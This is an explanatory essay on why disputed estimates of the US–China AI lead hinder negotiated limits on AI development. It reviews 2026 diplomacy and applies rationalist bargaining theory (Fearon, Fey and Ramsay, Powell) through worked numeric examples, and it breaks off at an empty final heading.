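# Disputed estimates of the AI lead as an obstacle to agreement between rival states

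## What a lead in AI is and why negotiators might need to agree on it

The United States and China build most of the world's most capable artificial intelligence systems, and since May 2026 their presidents have discussed how to manage the risks those systems pose. Some researchers and officials hope the two governments will eventually agree to limit, slow or coordinate AI development. Negotiators would have to settle what each side gives up, which depends in part on each side's starting position. The two countries do not agree on how far ahead the leader is, and neither can check the other's figures.

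### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It consists mainly of weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. Some developers publish the weights, so that anyone with enough hardware can run and modify the model. These are called open-weight models. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private, and users can reach the model only through the developer's own service. Most of the leading American companies keep their weights private, while several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have published many of theirs. This affects how well outsiders can measure a lead, because they can study an open-weight model on their own machines for as long as they like but can only send questions to a closed-weight one. They can do neither with an internal model, which its developer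 uses or tests but has not released.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as several hundred mathematics problems or software bugs to fix, with a scoring rule. Testers run different models on the same tasks and compare their scores.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run models. Most of it comes from specialized chips, many of them designed by the American company Nvidia. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often measure compute in H100 equivalents, named after an Nvidia data-center chip that went on sale in 2022. A country with 100,000 chips, each half as fast as an H100, has 50,000 H100 equivalents.

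### Ways of measuring a lead

A lead is how far one side's AI is ahead of the other's. Analysts express it in time, in test scores or in computing power:

- Months behind is the time between one side reaching a level of performance and the other side matching it.
- The score gap is the difference between the two sides' best results on the same benchmark on the same day.
- Compute stock is the total AI computing power that a country or company can use, and a lead in compute is the difference or the ratio between two such totals.

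These measures can move in opposite directions even when every figure is correct. For example, two hypothetical countries, A and B, might test their best models on the same 100-point test a year apart.

| | January 2030 | January 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| A's best score | 70 | 92 |
| B's best score | 50 | 84 |
| Score gap | 20 points | 8 points |
| Month in which A first reached B's score | September 2029 | May 2030 |
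| Months behind | 4 | 8 |
| A's compute stock (H100 equivalents) | 2 million | 6 million |
| B's compute stock (H100 equivalents) | 1 million | 3 million |

B's diplomats could say that their country closed more than half of the gap in test scores during the year, and A's diplomats could reply that B now trails by twice as many months. Both claims are true because A's progress on the test slowed as its score neared the top, where only the hardest questions remain and each further point takes longer to gain. Either side could also cite the compute figures, since A had twice as many chips as B in both years but its surplus grew from one million to three million.

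Real statements diverge in much the same way. Western experts generally put the United States about six months ahead on leading models, according to *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) in the New York Times. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China is probably "many years behind" in building its own chips. Both claims could be true, since one is about models and the other is about chips.

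Unlike the other two measures, compute is an input, and a country can get more or less out of it. A developer with fewer chips may find more efficient training methods or use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Test scores and the gap in months describe what a country's models can already do, while its stock of compute tells us more about what it could build next. A negotiator worried about the next three years might reasonably care more about chips than about today's test results.

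### What a baseline does in an agreement

A baseline is a description of each side's current position, from which an agreement's limits or concessions are measured. Some agreements do not need one. For example, two governments can promise to warn each other of accidents without knowing which has the better models. The starting position matters once they try to restrict what each side may build, and how it matters depends on the form of the restriction.

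Suppose that A and B negotiate over chips in January 2031. Everyone knows that A has 6 million chips. B knows that it has 3 million, but A's analysts can say only that B has between 2 million and 4 million.

Under a freeze, each side stops at what it holds on an agreed date. This preserves whatever lead exists on that date, so the effect of the freeze depends on each side's true holdings. If A has 6 million chips and B has 2 million, A keeps three times as many as B, but if B has 4 million, A keeps only one and a half times as many. B also has a reason to exaggerate its holdings. If it declared 4 million chips when it had 3 million, it could build another million later and still appear to comply.

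A ratio fixes the proportion between the two sides' chip stocks but lets both stocks grow or shrink. If the parties agree on two to one and A stays at 6 million chips, B is entitled to 3 million. On A's low estimate, B has 2 million and may build another million, but on A's high estimate, B has 4 million and must scrap a million. A disagreement over the present proportion therefore becomes a disagreement over which side is making the concession. The 2 million chips between A's two estimates equal a third of A's stock.

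An absolute cap sets the same limit for everyone. With a cap of 5 million chips, A must give up a million and B may build up to the limit, whichever estimate is correct. Negotiators can write this rule without agreeing on the gap, and an inspector need only check whether each side is above or below the cap. But A would still want to know how many chips B has before signing, since B could have room to add anywhere from 1 million to 3 million, and A's lead would disappear if B used all of it.

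Limits on the models themselves raise the same questions, but capability is harder to measure in useful units. Negotiators could freeze each side at its present best score, or forbid both from training a model that passes some test of dangerous ability. A ratio of capabilities would make little sense, because a model that scores 92 is not 1.1 times as capable as one that scores 84 in any way a treaty could use. If A instead offered to pause while B caught up, the length of the pause would depend on how many months B trails. An eight-month pause would bring B level if B trails by eight months and keeps up its pace. If B trails by only four, it would pass A halfway through the pause.

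### US–China diplomacy on AI in 2026

Before 2026, the United States and China had held one official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes as a mismatch. No official talks followed for more than two years. During Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls that decision significant. But the two leaders signed nothing on AI at the summit, as Stan (2026) notes in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

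American and Chinese accounts differed even on the reason for the talks. Bessent has said that the American lead makes talks possible. According to a July summary in Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

The first dialogue took place in September, during the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations in the United States, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Xi's state visit to Washington followed, with the summit on September 24. The White House then announced that the governments had set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits," with the next exchange due by November, and had agreed to create a channel for communicating about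 AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reproduces part of the White House fact sheet. Neither measure limits what either country may develop. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Associated Press reported no major breakthroughs from the summit, though analysts it consulted thought the working-level contacts were worthwhile (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

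The White House called the dialogue it had created with China the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue," using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, while China's foreign ministry called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue." On September 28, a ministry spokesperson said China wanted to keep talking to Washington but supported the United Nations as the main channel of AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

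American officials gave different impressions of the November round before it began. On November 10 Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology. The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio described the contacts so far as technical-level conversations with nothing to announce, according to Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). China's public summary left out the work on testing that Bessent had described. That work would come closest to the subject of measurement, since governments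 that share testing methods have at least the beginnings of a common measure.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Trump told NBC that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition," according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state account in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's version mentions no specific safety mechanism, and Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the same summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

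The next day, Bessent described the most concrete outcome. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. In the same interview, he presented this as separate from the competition and said that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026, carried from Reuters). Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained by the end of November how the pledge would work. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

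As of early December 2026, neither government has publicly proposed a limit on how capable either side's models may become. None of the measures they have announced requires a baseline. The warning channel, the exchange of views and the rule about human involvement in military decisions would be worded the same whether the gap were two months or two years. Washington restricts one of the quantities that could go into a baseline, but it does so on its own. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power.

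The baseline problem would arise in full only in a negotiation that has not begun, but it already has some effect. Trump has said he hesitates over guardrails because he wants to preserve American leadership, and a government that reasons this way needs some estimate of the lead to judge how much a guardrail would reduce it.

Analysts disagree about how much the disputed estimates matter. Some think they block agreement, because rivals who cannot check each other's figures cannot tell whether a proposed deal is fair or safe to sign. Others think the real obstacle is commitment, because a deal will fail if one side later has both the power and the motive to break it, even if the initial figures were accurate. Some even argue that knowing the exact gap could make matters worse, because rivals who learn that they are nearly level may take greater risks to get ahead. Others think negotiators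 can verify enough of the starting position to proceed, or choose limits that do not depend on it.

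## The view that disputed estimates prevent a deal

The most developed argument that disputed estimates block agreement comes from political scientists who study the causes of war. War is expensive for both sides, so two governments that could foresee its result should prefer to settle on similar terms and avoid the expense. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) gave two main reasons why rational leaders might fail to reach such a settlement. Leaders may have private information about their own strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they may face a commitment problem, in which one side would later have reason to break the deal. The claim that the disputed AI lead prevents a deal relies on the argument about private information.

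### The bargaining range

In Fearon's model, two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, such as a piece of territory. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting reduces A's payoff by cA and B's by cB, in the same units as the prize. A's expected payoff from war is therefore p − cA, and B's is 1 − p − cB.

Suppose that A and B divide the prize peacefully, with a share x for A and 1 − x for B. A prefers this to fighting if x is greater than p − cA. B prefers it if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, which means that x must be less than p + cB. Both therefore prefer any split between p − cA and p + cB to war. These splits form the bargaining range, which has a width of cA + cB and so exists whenever fighting has any cost.

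In an example from Fearon, two players can share $100 if they agree on a split. Otherwise each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average ($50 minus the $20 cost), so any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off. This holds only if the players do not enjoy gambling and can divide the prize finely. Fearon thinks both conditions usually hold between governments, which can add money or concessions on other issues to even out a settlement.

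The width of the range does not depend on p. If each side's costs are 0.1 and A has an even chance of winning, the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6. If A has an 80 percent chance, it runs from 0.7 to 0.9. The range shifts in A's favor but stays 0.2 wide. The University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC, 2025) also concludes, in an essay on this approach, that power affects who gains more in a settlement, not the probability of war. So a large lead in AI would not by itself be an obstacle to a deal, provided both sides agreed on its size.

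### When the two sides' estimates differ

Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 0.8, while B puts A's chance at 0.5. Each side would still lose 0.1 by fighting. A will accept no less than 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and B will give up no more than 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. No split satisfies both, even though war would leave them with 0.2 less in total than a settlement.

Let pA be A's estimate of its own chance and pB be B's estimate of A's chance. In general, no deal is possible when pA − cA is greater than pB + cB, which means that the difference between the estimates, pA − pB, exceeds the sum of the costs, cA + cB. In the example, the difference is 0.3 and the costs sum to 0.2. If each side's cost were 0.2 instead, the same disagreement would leave a range of possible deals from 0.6 to 0.7.

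The size of a dispute over the lead therefore matters only relative to what the two sides expect to lose without a deal. The direction of the dispute matters too. If A thought its chance was 0.5 while B feared A's chance was 0.8, A would settle for 0.4 and B would offer as much as 0.9, so the disagreement would make a deal easier. Disputed estimates make a deal harder only when each side rates its own chance higher than its rival does.

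Fearon points out that rational leaders would know that A has one true chance of winning, and hence that some acceptable split exists, but they could not tell which one. If A's true chance is 0.8, the acceptable splits give A between 0.7 and 0.9, and if it is 0.5, they give A between 0.4 and 0.6. These ranges do not overlap, so if the two sides hold these different estimates, each can reject the other's best offer in good faith.

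### How uncertainty can sink a deal that exists

A smaller disagreement can also prevent a deal if one side decides to gamble. Fearon analyzes a game in which A, unsure of B's costs, makes a single demand that B must either accept or fight. *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, by Slantchev and Tarar, presents a version in which A is unsure of B's strength, which is closer to a dispute over a lead.

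Suppose B is either strong, in which case A would win a conflict with probability 0.5, or weak, in which case A would win with probability 0.8. B knows which it is, but A thinks the two equally likely. Conflict would do damage worth 0.1 to each side, so a strong B will accept any demand up to 0.6 and a weak B any demand up to 0.9. A's sensible choices are to demand 0.6, which either type would accept, or 0.9, which only a weak B would accept.

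| A's demand | If B is strong | If B is weak | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | B accepts, A gets 0.6 | B accepts, A gets 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | B fights, A gets 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | B accepts, A gets 0.9 | 0.65 |

A is rational to demand 0.9 because it does better on average that way, even though half the time the result is a war that both sides would have given something up to avoid. The safe demand would do better only if A thought B was more than 60 percent likely to be strong.

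The beliefs in this example are close enough for a deal. A's average estimate of its own chance of winning is 0.65, and a strong B's estimate of A's chance is 0.5. The difference of 0.15 is less than the two sides' combined costs of 0.2. Both sides would accept a demand of 0.6, and A would prefer it to certain war, which is worth 0.55 to A on average. A passes it up because B might be weak and accept a larger demand. So removing the difference between two official estimates would not be enough if the leader still saw a fair chance that its rival was bluffing. Higher costs would also help. If each side's cost were 0.2, a strong B would accept 0.7, gambling on a larger demand would be worth 0.65 to A, and A would make the safe demand.

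### Why talking does not close the difference

B cannot resolve A's uncertainty just by saying how strong it is, because a weak B gains by claiming to be strong. If A believes the claim, it demands 0.6 and B keeps 0.4, whereas an honest weak B would keep only 0.1. A strong B truthfully makes the same claim, so A learns nothing from it. Fearon proves a general version of this for the case in which A is unsure about B's costs and announcements are free. As long as A does not choose its demands at random, it makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war does not change.

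A state's claims are more credible when bluffing would harm it. Fearon lists five ways in which states make bluffing harder: building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making public commitments that would hurt leaders at home if they backed down. Such a signal works only if a weaker state would not want to send it, so it often has to carry some risk of war. In AI, the nearest equivalents might be releasing a very capable model or building an enormous data center. A weak developer could not easily imitate either, but the release would let competitors study the model, and the data center would speed up the race that the negotiators wanted to slow.

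The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 is Fearon's main historical example of a dispute about strength. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while Japan's chief of staff estimated an even chance if Japan attacked at once, so the two sides' estimated chances of victory added up to well over 1. The Japanese knew more because they had better intelligence on Russian forces in the region and a clearer idea of how much their own army had improved. Most historians who have studied the case think that Tokyo would have compromised if Russia had. But Japan could not usefully share what it knew. The Russians would have had no reason to believe statements about the quality of the Japanese army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely.

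Statements about intentions failed in a similar way in July 1914. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador on July 21 that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had written to his ambassador in London that there was certain to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg." Berlin expected Russia to talk tough whatever it intended, so the warning had little effect. Meanwhile, Germany's chancellor was hiding how firmly Berlin backed Austria because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. Fearon thinks this concealment may be why Britain did not give a stronger warning until July 29.

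### From war to an AI race

The same reasoning applies to AI if war is replaced with an unrestrained race, in which each country builds as fast as it can without agreed limits. The prize is whatever the two countries expect to gain from being ahead, including markets, military power and influence over the technology's rules. A deal is a set of limits that leaves A with some share of that prize. If A thinks racing would bring it 80 percent of the prize, it will want limits that preserve most of its lead. If B thinks the two are level, it will want limits that treat them as equals. If racing would also lose each side the equivalent of 10 percent of the prize, they cannot agree.

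The translation from war to an AI race is imperfect in several ways. A war usually ends with a winner, while an AI race may not end at all. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American company that makes the Claude models, objects to the word "race" because it can suggest a finish line after which one side has won for good. The arithmetic is still the same for sides that are indifferent to risk if p stands for the share of the advantage that A expects over time, instead of its chance of taking everything.

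A more serious difference is that the race has already begun. In the theory of war, two states at peace bargain over a dispute and fight if bargaining fails. The United States and China are racing while they talk, so each month without agreement brings part of the harm of failure. They can also resume talks after a refusal, and each can watch what the other releases in between. This gives them more chances to correct their estimates than A has in a game with a single demand.

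A war imposes separate losses on each side, whereas a race costs each side money and also creates a risk of accidents that could harm both, whoever is ahead. Suppose both sides believe that racing carries a 10 percent chance of an accident that destroys the prize for everyone, and that a deal would remove this risk. A still thinks that it would otherwise get 80 percent of the prize, while B puts A's share at half. After subtracting the 0.1 that racing costs each side, A now expects 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.62 from racing. B expects 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.35, so it will let A have up to 0.65. Both sides would therefore accept a deal that gives A between 0.62 and 0.65, although neither has changed its estimate of the lead. On these numbers, any accident risk above about 8 percent would make a deal possible.

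This fear helps only if both sides share it. If B believes in the 10 percent risk and A does not, A goes back to demanding 0.7 and there is no deal. Rivals could dispute the danger as easily as the lead, and a side that wanted better terms might understate its fear of an accident.

A government might also see racing as a benefit. Bessent said in May that the administration did not want to "stifle innovation" and was looking for the most innovation together with the highest level of safety (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). If A expects to lose 0.1 more in products and discoveries than it saves by accepting limits, its cost of racing is −0.1. B's cost is 0.1, so the two costs sum to zero. The bargaining range is then empty even if the two sides agree exactly on the lead, so disputed estimates are no longer what blocks the deal.

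Dividing what is at stake may be the easiest part of reaching a deal. Fearon argues that concessions on other subjects can make a dispute easier to divide, and the United States and China held their September 2026 dialogue on AI during trade consultations. Lawder notes that, at the time of the May summit, the United States had reportedly cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip. Permission to buy chips could compensate a state for an unfavorable limit, but it would also increase that state's future strength, which raises the commitment problem.

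### Reasons to overstate or understate a lead

A government that wants better terms has a reason to exaggerate its strength. In the example with a strong and a weak B, a successful bluff raised B's share from 0.1 to 0.4. A leader gains in the same way by persuading its rival that its lead is larger than it is, since a rival that expects to do badly in a race will accept less.

Whether a country gains by overstating or understating its strength can depend on the form of the limit. Under a freeze on chip stocks, a country gains by declaring too many chips, but if the leader offers to pause until its rival catches up, the rival gains by appearing weaker than it is. A negotiator told that a country is 12 months behind would need to know which kind of deal that country wants before adjusting the figure up or down.

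States also conceal strength for reasons unrelated to the terms of a deal. Fearon mentions the fear of becoming vulnerable and the wish not to look like the aggressor, and both have counterparts in AI. A company that has found a more efficient way to train models loses some of its advantage if it proves this by explaining the method. A country that is catching up may not want its rival to notice, since the rival could tighten chip controls in response. A leader may keep quiet about its best systems to avoid frightening the other side into a crash program.

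An AI developer looking for customers or investors wants to seem ahead, while one that wants permission to buy foreign chips has reason to stress its shortage of them. Anthropic's paper reports that executives at leading Chinese AI companies worry about falling further behind for lack of computing power, and takes this as confirmation that American export controls work. It also says that the main Chinese voices calling the controls futile seem to be officials and state media, who are "likely angling to influence US policymakers." Both readings are plausible, but the executives would also benefit from looser controls, so they have a motive to describe the shortage as severe. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter controls, which gives it a motive to describe the American lead as real but easy to lose. These motives don't make any of the statements false, but a listener cannot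 learn much from them, because each speaker would probably have said the same thing if the facts had been somewhat different.

### Whether rational rivals can both stay optimistic

The idea that disagreements about strength cause wars is older than Fearon's model. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength." Political scientists call this mutual optimism. Blainey attributed it largely to national moods and the evasion of reality, so his version does not need rational leaders. Fearon's model does, which makes the disagreement harder to explain. Two rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate, and if their information differs, each should realize that the other may know something and adjust.

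Fey and Ramsay developed this objection in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to compare, the higher number wins, the loser pays the winner and both pay a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens. Suppose each plans to play only with a better-than-average roll, which is a 4, 5 or 6. Alice then cannot win with a 4, so she should not play with one. Bob can work this out, so he should not play with a 4 either. The same reasoning then rules out a 5. If both play only with a 6, they will always tie and lose the fee, so nobody plays, whatever the roll.

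Fey and Ramsay prove that the same holds for states. If both start from the same assumptions about how likely each situation is, and the outbreak of war is plain to both, rational leaders will not go to war out of mutual optimism. Each side should treat the other's willingness to fight as a sign that it has underestimated its opponent. The result holds even if leaders reason poorly in some ways, such as by ignoring bad news.

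In the case of AI, this means the American government should lower its estimate of its lead if China turns down terms that would suit a country far behind, and China should raise its estimate of that lead if Washington refuses terms that would suit a country only slightly ahead. Each refusal should bring the estimates closer, until the difference is smaller than the cost of racing.

Fey and Ramsay's theorem assumes that war happens only if both sides choose it and that either side can always have a settlement instead. In a 2011 reply, Slantchev and Tarar object that this allows one state to impose peace on another that would rather fight. In their own model, state A can demand too much and state B can refuse. War then occurs exactly when A is confident that B is weak but B is strong, so mutual optimism is necessary and sufficient for war.

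Fey and Ramsay also objected that, in models of this sort, once B has refused, A knows that B is strong and would like to make a better offer, but the rules of the game do not let it. Slantchev and Tarar answer that this is true only if B must be one of two types. With three types, A may learn from the first refusal that B is not weak, but still hope that B is only moderately strong and so gamble again. Slantchev and Tarar also find that if A could always reopen negotiations before the fighting started, a state that was happy with the existing situation would keep making unacceptable offers and never have to concede anything, which they regard as absurd.

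An AI race seems closer to Slantchev and Tarar's assumptions about consent, because one country cannot end the race by choosing to settle if the other keeps building. But endless negotiations, which seem absurd in the case of war, are less absurd for AI. No deadline forces either side to decide, and a leader content to keep racing can hold polite talks for years without offering limits its rival would accept. The rival can only build faster, because it has no equivalent of going to war to cut the talks short.

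Later work by Fey and Ramsay limits what mutual optimism can explain, but it doesn't show that disputed estimates are harmless. In Slantchev and Tarar's basic model, only one side has private information. In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), Fey and Ramsay find that across a wide range of models in which either side can choose to fight, war and mutual optimism can each occur without the other. In *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War* (2016), they call mutual optimism at best a partial explanation. The gamble in the table above fits this conclusion, since A risks a war even though its average estimate and B's are close enough for a deal.

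The best support for the view comes from a separate paper by the same critics, Fey and Ramsay's *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*. They looked for results that would hold for every possible negotiating procedure, whoever makes the offers and with or without a mediator. They found that if the two sides are unsure only about each other's costs of fighting, some procedures avoid war entirely. If the sides are unsure about each other's strength and the costs of war are low, every procedure that relies on voluntary agreement leaves some chance of war. A third party can remove that chance by adding money to the settlement, but better diplomacy alone cannot.

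A disputed AI lead is a form of uncertainty about strength. If Washington and Beijing both think that racing has few downsides, this result suggests that no forum or format for the talks could guarantee a deal, though it does not rule one out. The result applies only when the downsides are few, so it might not hold if the governments came to fear accidents more.

### Sides that read the same evidence differently

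All of these arguments assume that rational sides differ because they know different things. In 2004, Alastair Smith and Allan Stam built a model without that assumption. Two countries start with different ideas of how the world works, so the same evidence can leave them with different estimates. Their example is two countries watching a new weapon in someone else's war. Smith and Stam later defended the approach as a useful way to study how rational opponents might settle their disagreements during a war (Smith and Stam (2006), *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"*).

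Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, had criticized the model as unnecessary. They argue that saying states fight because they began with different beliefs is close to saying they fight because they like to. They also show that states with the same starting beliefs can disagree about shared evidence if each also has some private knowledge. In one of their examples, country A puts its chance of winning at 1/2 and B puts A's chance at 1/3. Both then learn the same fact, which rules out one of six possible situations. A now puts its chance at 1 and B puts it at 1/2, so the gap between their estimates grows from 1/6 to 1/2.

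For AI, the two accounts suggest different remedies. If the United States and China disagree because each is hiding something, disclosure should eventually help, even if the first shared data makes the dispute worse. Disclosure may not be enough if they have different theories of progress. Anthropic treats computing power as the most important ingredient and says that efficient methods multiply it but cannot replace it. Someone who thinks a chip shortage is forcing Chinese companies to invent better methods could estimate a much smaller lead from the same chip count, so verifying the count might not settle the dispute.

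Fearon suspects that this kind of disagreement is common. Under a strict definition of rationality, he says, only private information can explain why two sides disagree, but he accepts that analysts with the same facts may reach different conclusions because war is complicated. If private information about military strength were often decisive, leaders ought to lower their estimates of their chances of victory when an opponent stands firm. Fearon wrote that he did not know of a single clear instance of this in any international crisis, although leaders often revise their view of an opponent's willingness to fight. This is awkward for his own account of disputes about strength, and at least as awkward for Fey and Ramsay, whose argument depends on leaders reasoning like Alice and Bob. If officials do not lower their opinion of their own side when a rival refuses an offer, bargaining will not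 make the estimates converge.

### The claim that a recognized lead helps talks

In American politics, the view usually appears as a claim that talks go better when the United States is clearly ahead. On May 14, during Trump's visit to Beijing, Bessent said that the United States and China could have "wholesome discussions" on AI "because we are in the lead," and that he did not think the same discussions would be taking place if China were as far ahead (CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026)). According to Lawder, Bessent also said that Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails because of the American lead.

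In a paper published the same day, Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they closed gaps in chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models through distillation. The company says such a lead would "augment" efforts to engage with Chinese experts on AI safety, and that the prospects for engagement are best when the American advantage is large. It expects a lead to give the United States more influence over AI safety in China and more leverage to win Beijing's cooperation. It argues separately that companies in a close race feel pressure to release models without proper precautions, and that governments could hesitate to regulate them for fear of falling behind.

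In Fearon's model, a bigger lead moves the bargaining range in the leader's favor but does not widen it. A bigger lead could still help the two sides reach a deal if it were easier to agree on. If each side's analysts could be wrong by up to six months in either direction, a state that was three months behind could think it was ahead. A state that was 18 months behind would still put the gap at 12 months or more, so both governments would at least know who was ahead.

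But two states can agree on who is ahead and still not agree on terms. If A puts its expected share at 0.9 and B puts A's share at 0.6, both think A leads. With costs of 0.1 each, though, A demands at least 0.8 and B offers no more than 0.7. Disagreement over the size of a large lead can therefore leave them as far apart as disagreement over a small one.

The discussions that Bessent described in May did not test this view. Their stated purpose was a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting powerful models. Both governments want to prevent that whatever the size of the gap, so they did not have to bargain over shares. Bessent also expected something closer to a leader's terms. Lawder reports that he told CNBC the United States would put American best practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world." China would have reason to accept such rules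 only if it agreed that it was behind and likely to remain so.

Some Chinese state media and commentators described the opposite situation, saying that Washington had asked for talks out of fear. Bessent's remarks could not have persuaded them, because an American official would claim the lead in public whether it was large or small. Bessent also implied that Washington would be reluctant to negotiate if China were ahead, and a government that feels this way should expect its rival to resist being called the one behind. Anthropic puts the present American lead in models at "at least several months" and adds that such estimates are "necessarily uncertain." China would have little reason to accept as a baseline an uncertain estimate from an American company with its own interest in the answer.

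## The view that better estimates would not bring a deal

If private information is the main obstacle to a deal, publishing the exact American lead, through an inspector both governments trust, should make a deal easier to reach. Political scientists who emphasize commitment problems doubt that it would, and so do some theorists of technology races, who think that knowing the gap can make rivals more reckless. The two arguments are independent of each other.

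### Why a deal can fail when everyone knows the numbers

Powell (2006) argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that private information explains some wars poorly. Each side ought to learn the other's strength by fighting, so a war that began over mistaken estimates should end once the estimates improve. But 70 of the 123 civil wars that started between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Fearon himself had observed that, after a few years, both sides of an insurgency usually understand each other's strength and tactics well.

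The start of the Second World War in Europe is also hard to reconcile with the usual models, in which a state that knew exactly what would satisfy its opponent would always concede it to avoid the losses of war. Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s and made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. It went to war after it became more certain of what he wanted. A few days before the war, the British foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him."

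Powell therefore studied bargaining without uncertainty. Two sides divide a prize that renews in every period, and neither can bind itself to future divisions. Either can use force to lock in an expected share, but doing so destroys part of the prize. The share each could lock in changes over time.

An example shows how such bargaining can break down. A prize worth 1 becomes available in each of three periods. Either side can contest the division once. A contest reduces each side's payoff by 0.2, and the winner takes that period's prize and all later ones. The laggard has an even chance of winning if it contests in the first period, but by the second the leader has moved further ahead and the laggard's chance is one in ten. Both sides know all these numbers.

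If the laggard contests at once, it and the leader can each expect 0.5 × 3 − 0.2 = 1.3. An even split in all three periods would give each 1.5. But a contest in the second period would be worth only 0.1 × 2 − 0.2 = 0 to the laggard, so the leader could then demand the whole prize. The laggard can therefore count only on what it receives in the first period.

| Outcome | Laggard gets | Leader gets |
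|---|---|---|
| Contest in the first period | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Even split in all three periods | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Even split in the first period, then the leader takes everything | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Laggard takes everything in the first period, then the leader does | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The last row is the most generous offer that the leader can deliver before it pulls away. The leader would make this offer, because 2.0 is better than the 1.3 it expects from a contest. The laggard still does better by contesting, so the two end up with a total of 2.6 instead of 3, although neither has misjudged anything. Both would prefer a reliable guarantee to a fight, as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, but both know that the rising state's guarantee will be worthless once it is dominant.

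The example lets the leader set the terms once it is ahead. Powell uses a stricter test, based on how much the leader could concede later before it would prefer a contest. The prize remaining in the second period is worth 2, and a contest is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.6 to the leader, so a laggard that bargained very well could keep 0.4. Its total would be 1.4, just enough to make a deal possible. If the leader had become so dominant that it could win a contest at no cost, the laggard could keep only 0.2, for a total of 1.2, and no deal would be possible however well it bargained.

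The condition is simpler when the prize renews indefinitely and both sides are patient, because a concession in one period then hardly matters. Bargaining breaks down if the shift in the chance of winning, multiplied by the fraction of the prize that a contest leaves intact, exceeds the fraction it destroys. If a contest destroys a fifth of the prize, a sudden shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough, and the shift in the example is 40 points. The same shift spread over many periods might do no harm, so the current size of the lead matters less than how fast it is about to change.

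The same reasoning applies to concessions that make the other side stronger, such as permission to buy chips. Fearon found that two states can bargain over such things without fighting as long as each concession changes the balance of power only slightly. Powell showed that, if fighting destroys a fixed share of the prize, bargaining breaks down only if the jump in power is fairly large, again at least 25 points when that share is a fifth. A leading state could therefore sell chips more safely in modest batches than in one transfer that let its rival train a class of model it could not train before.

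### A lead that compounds

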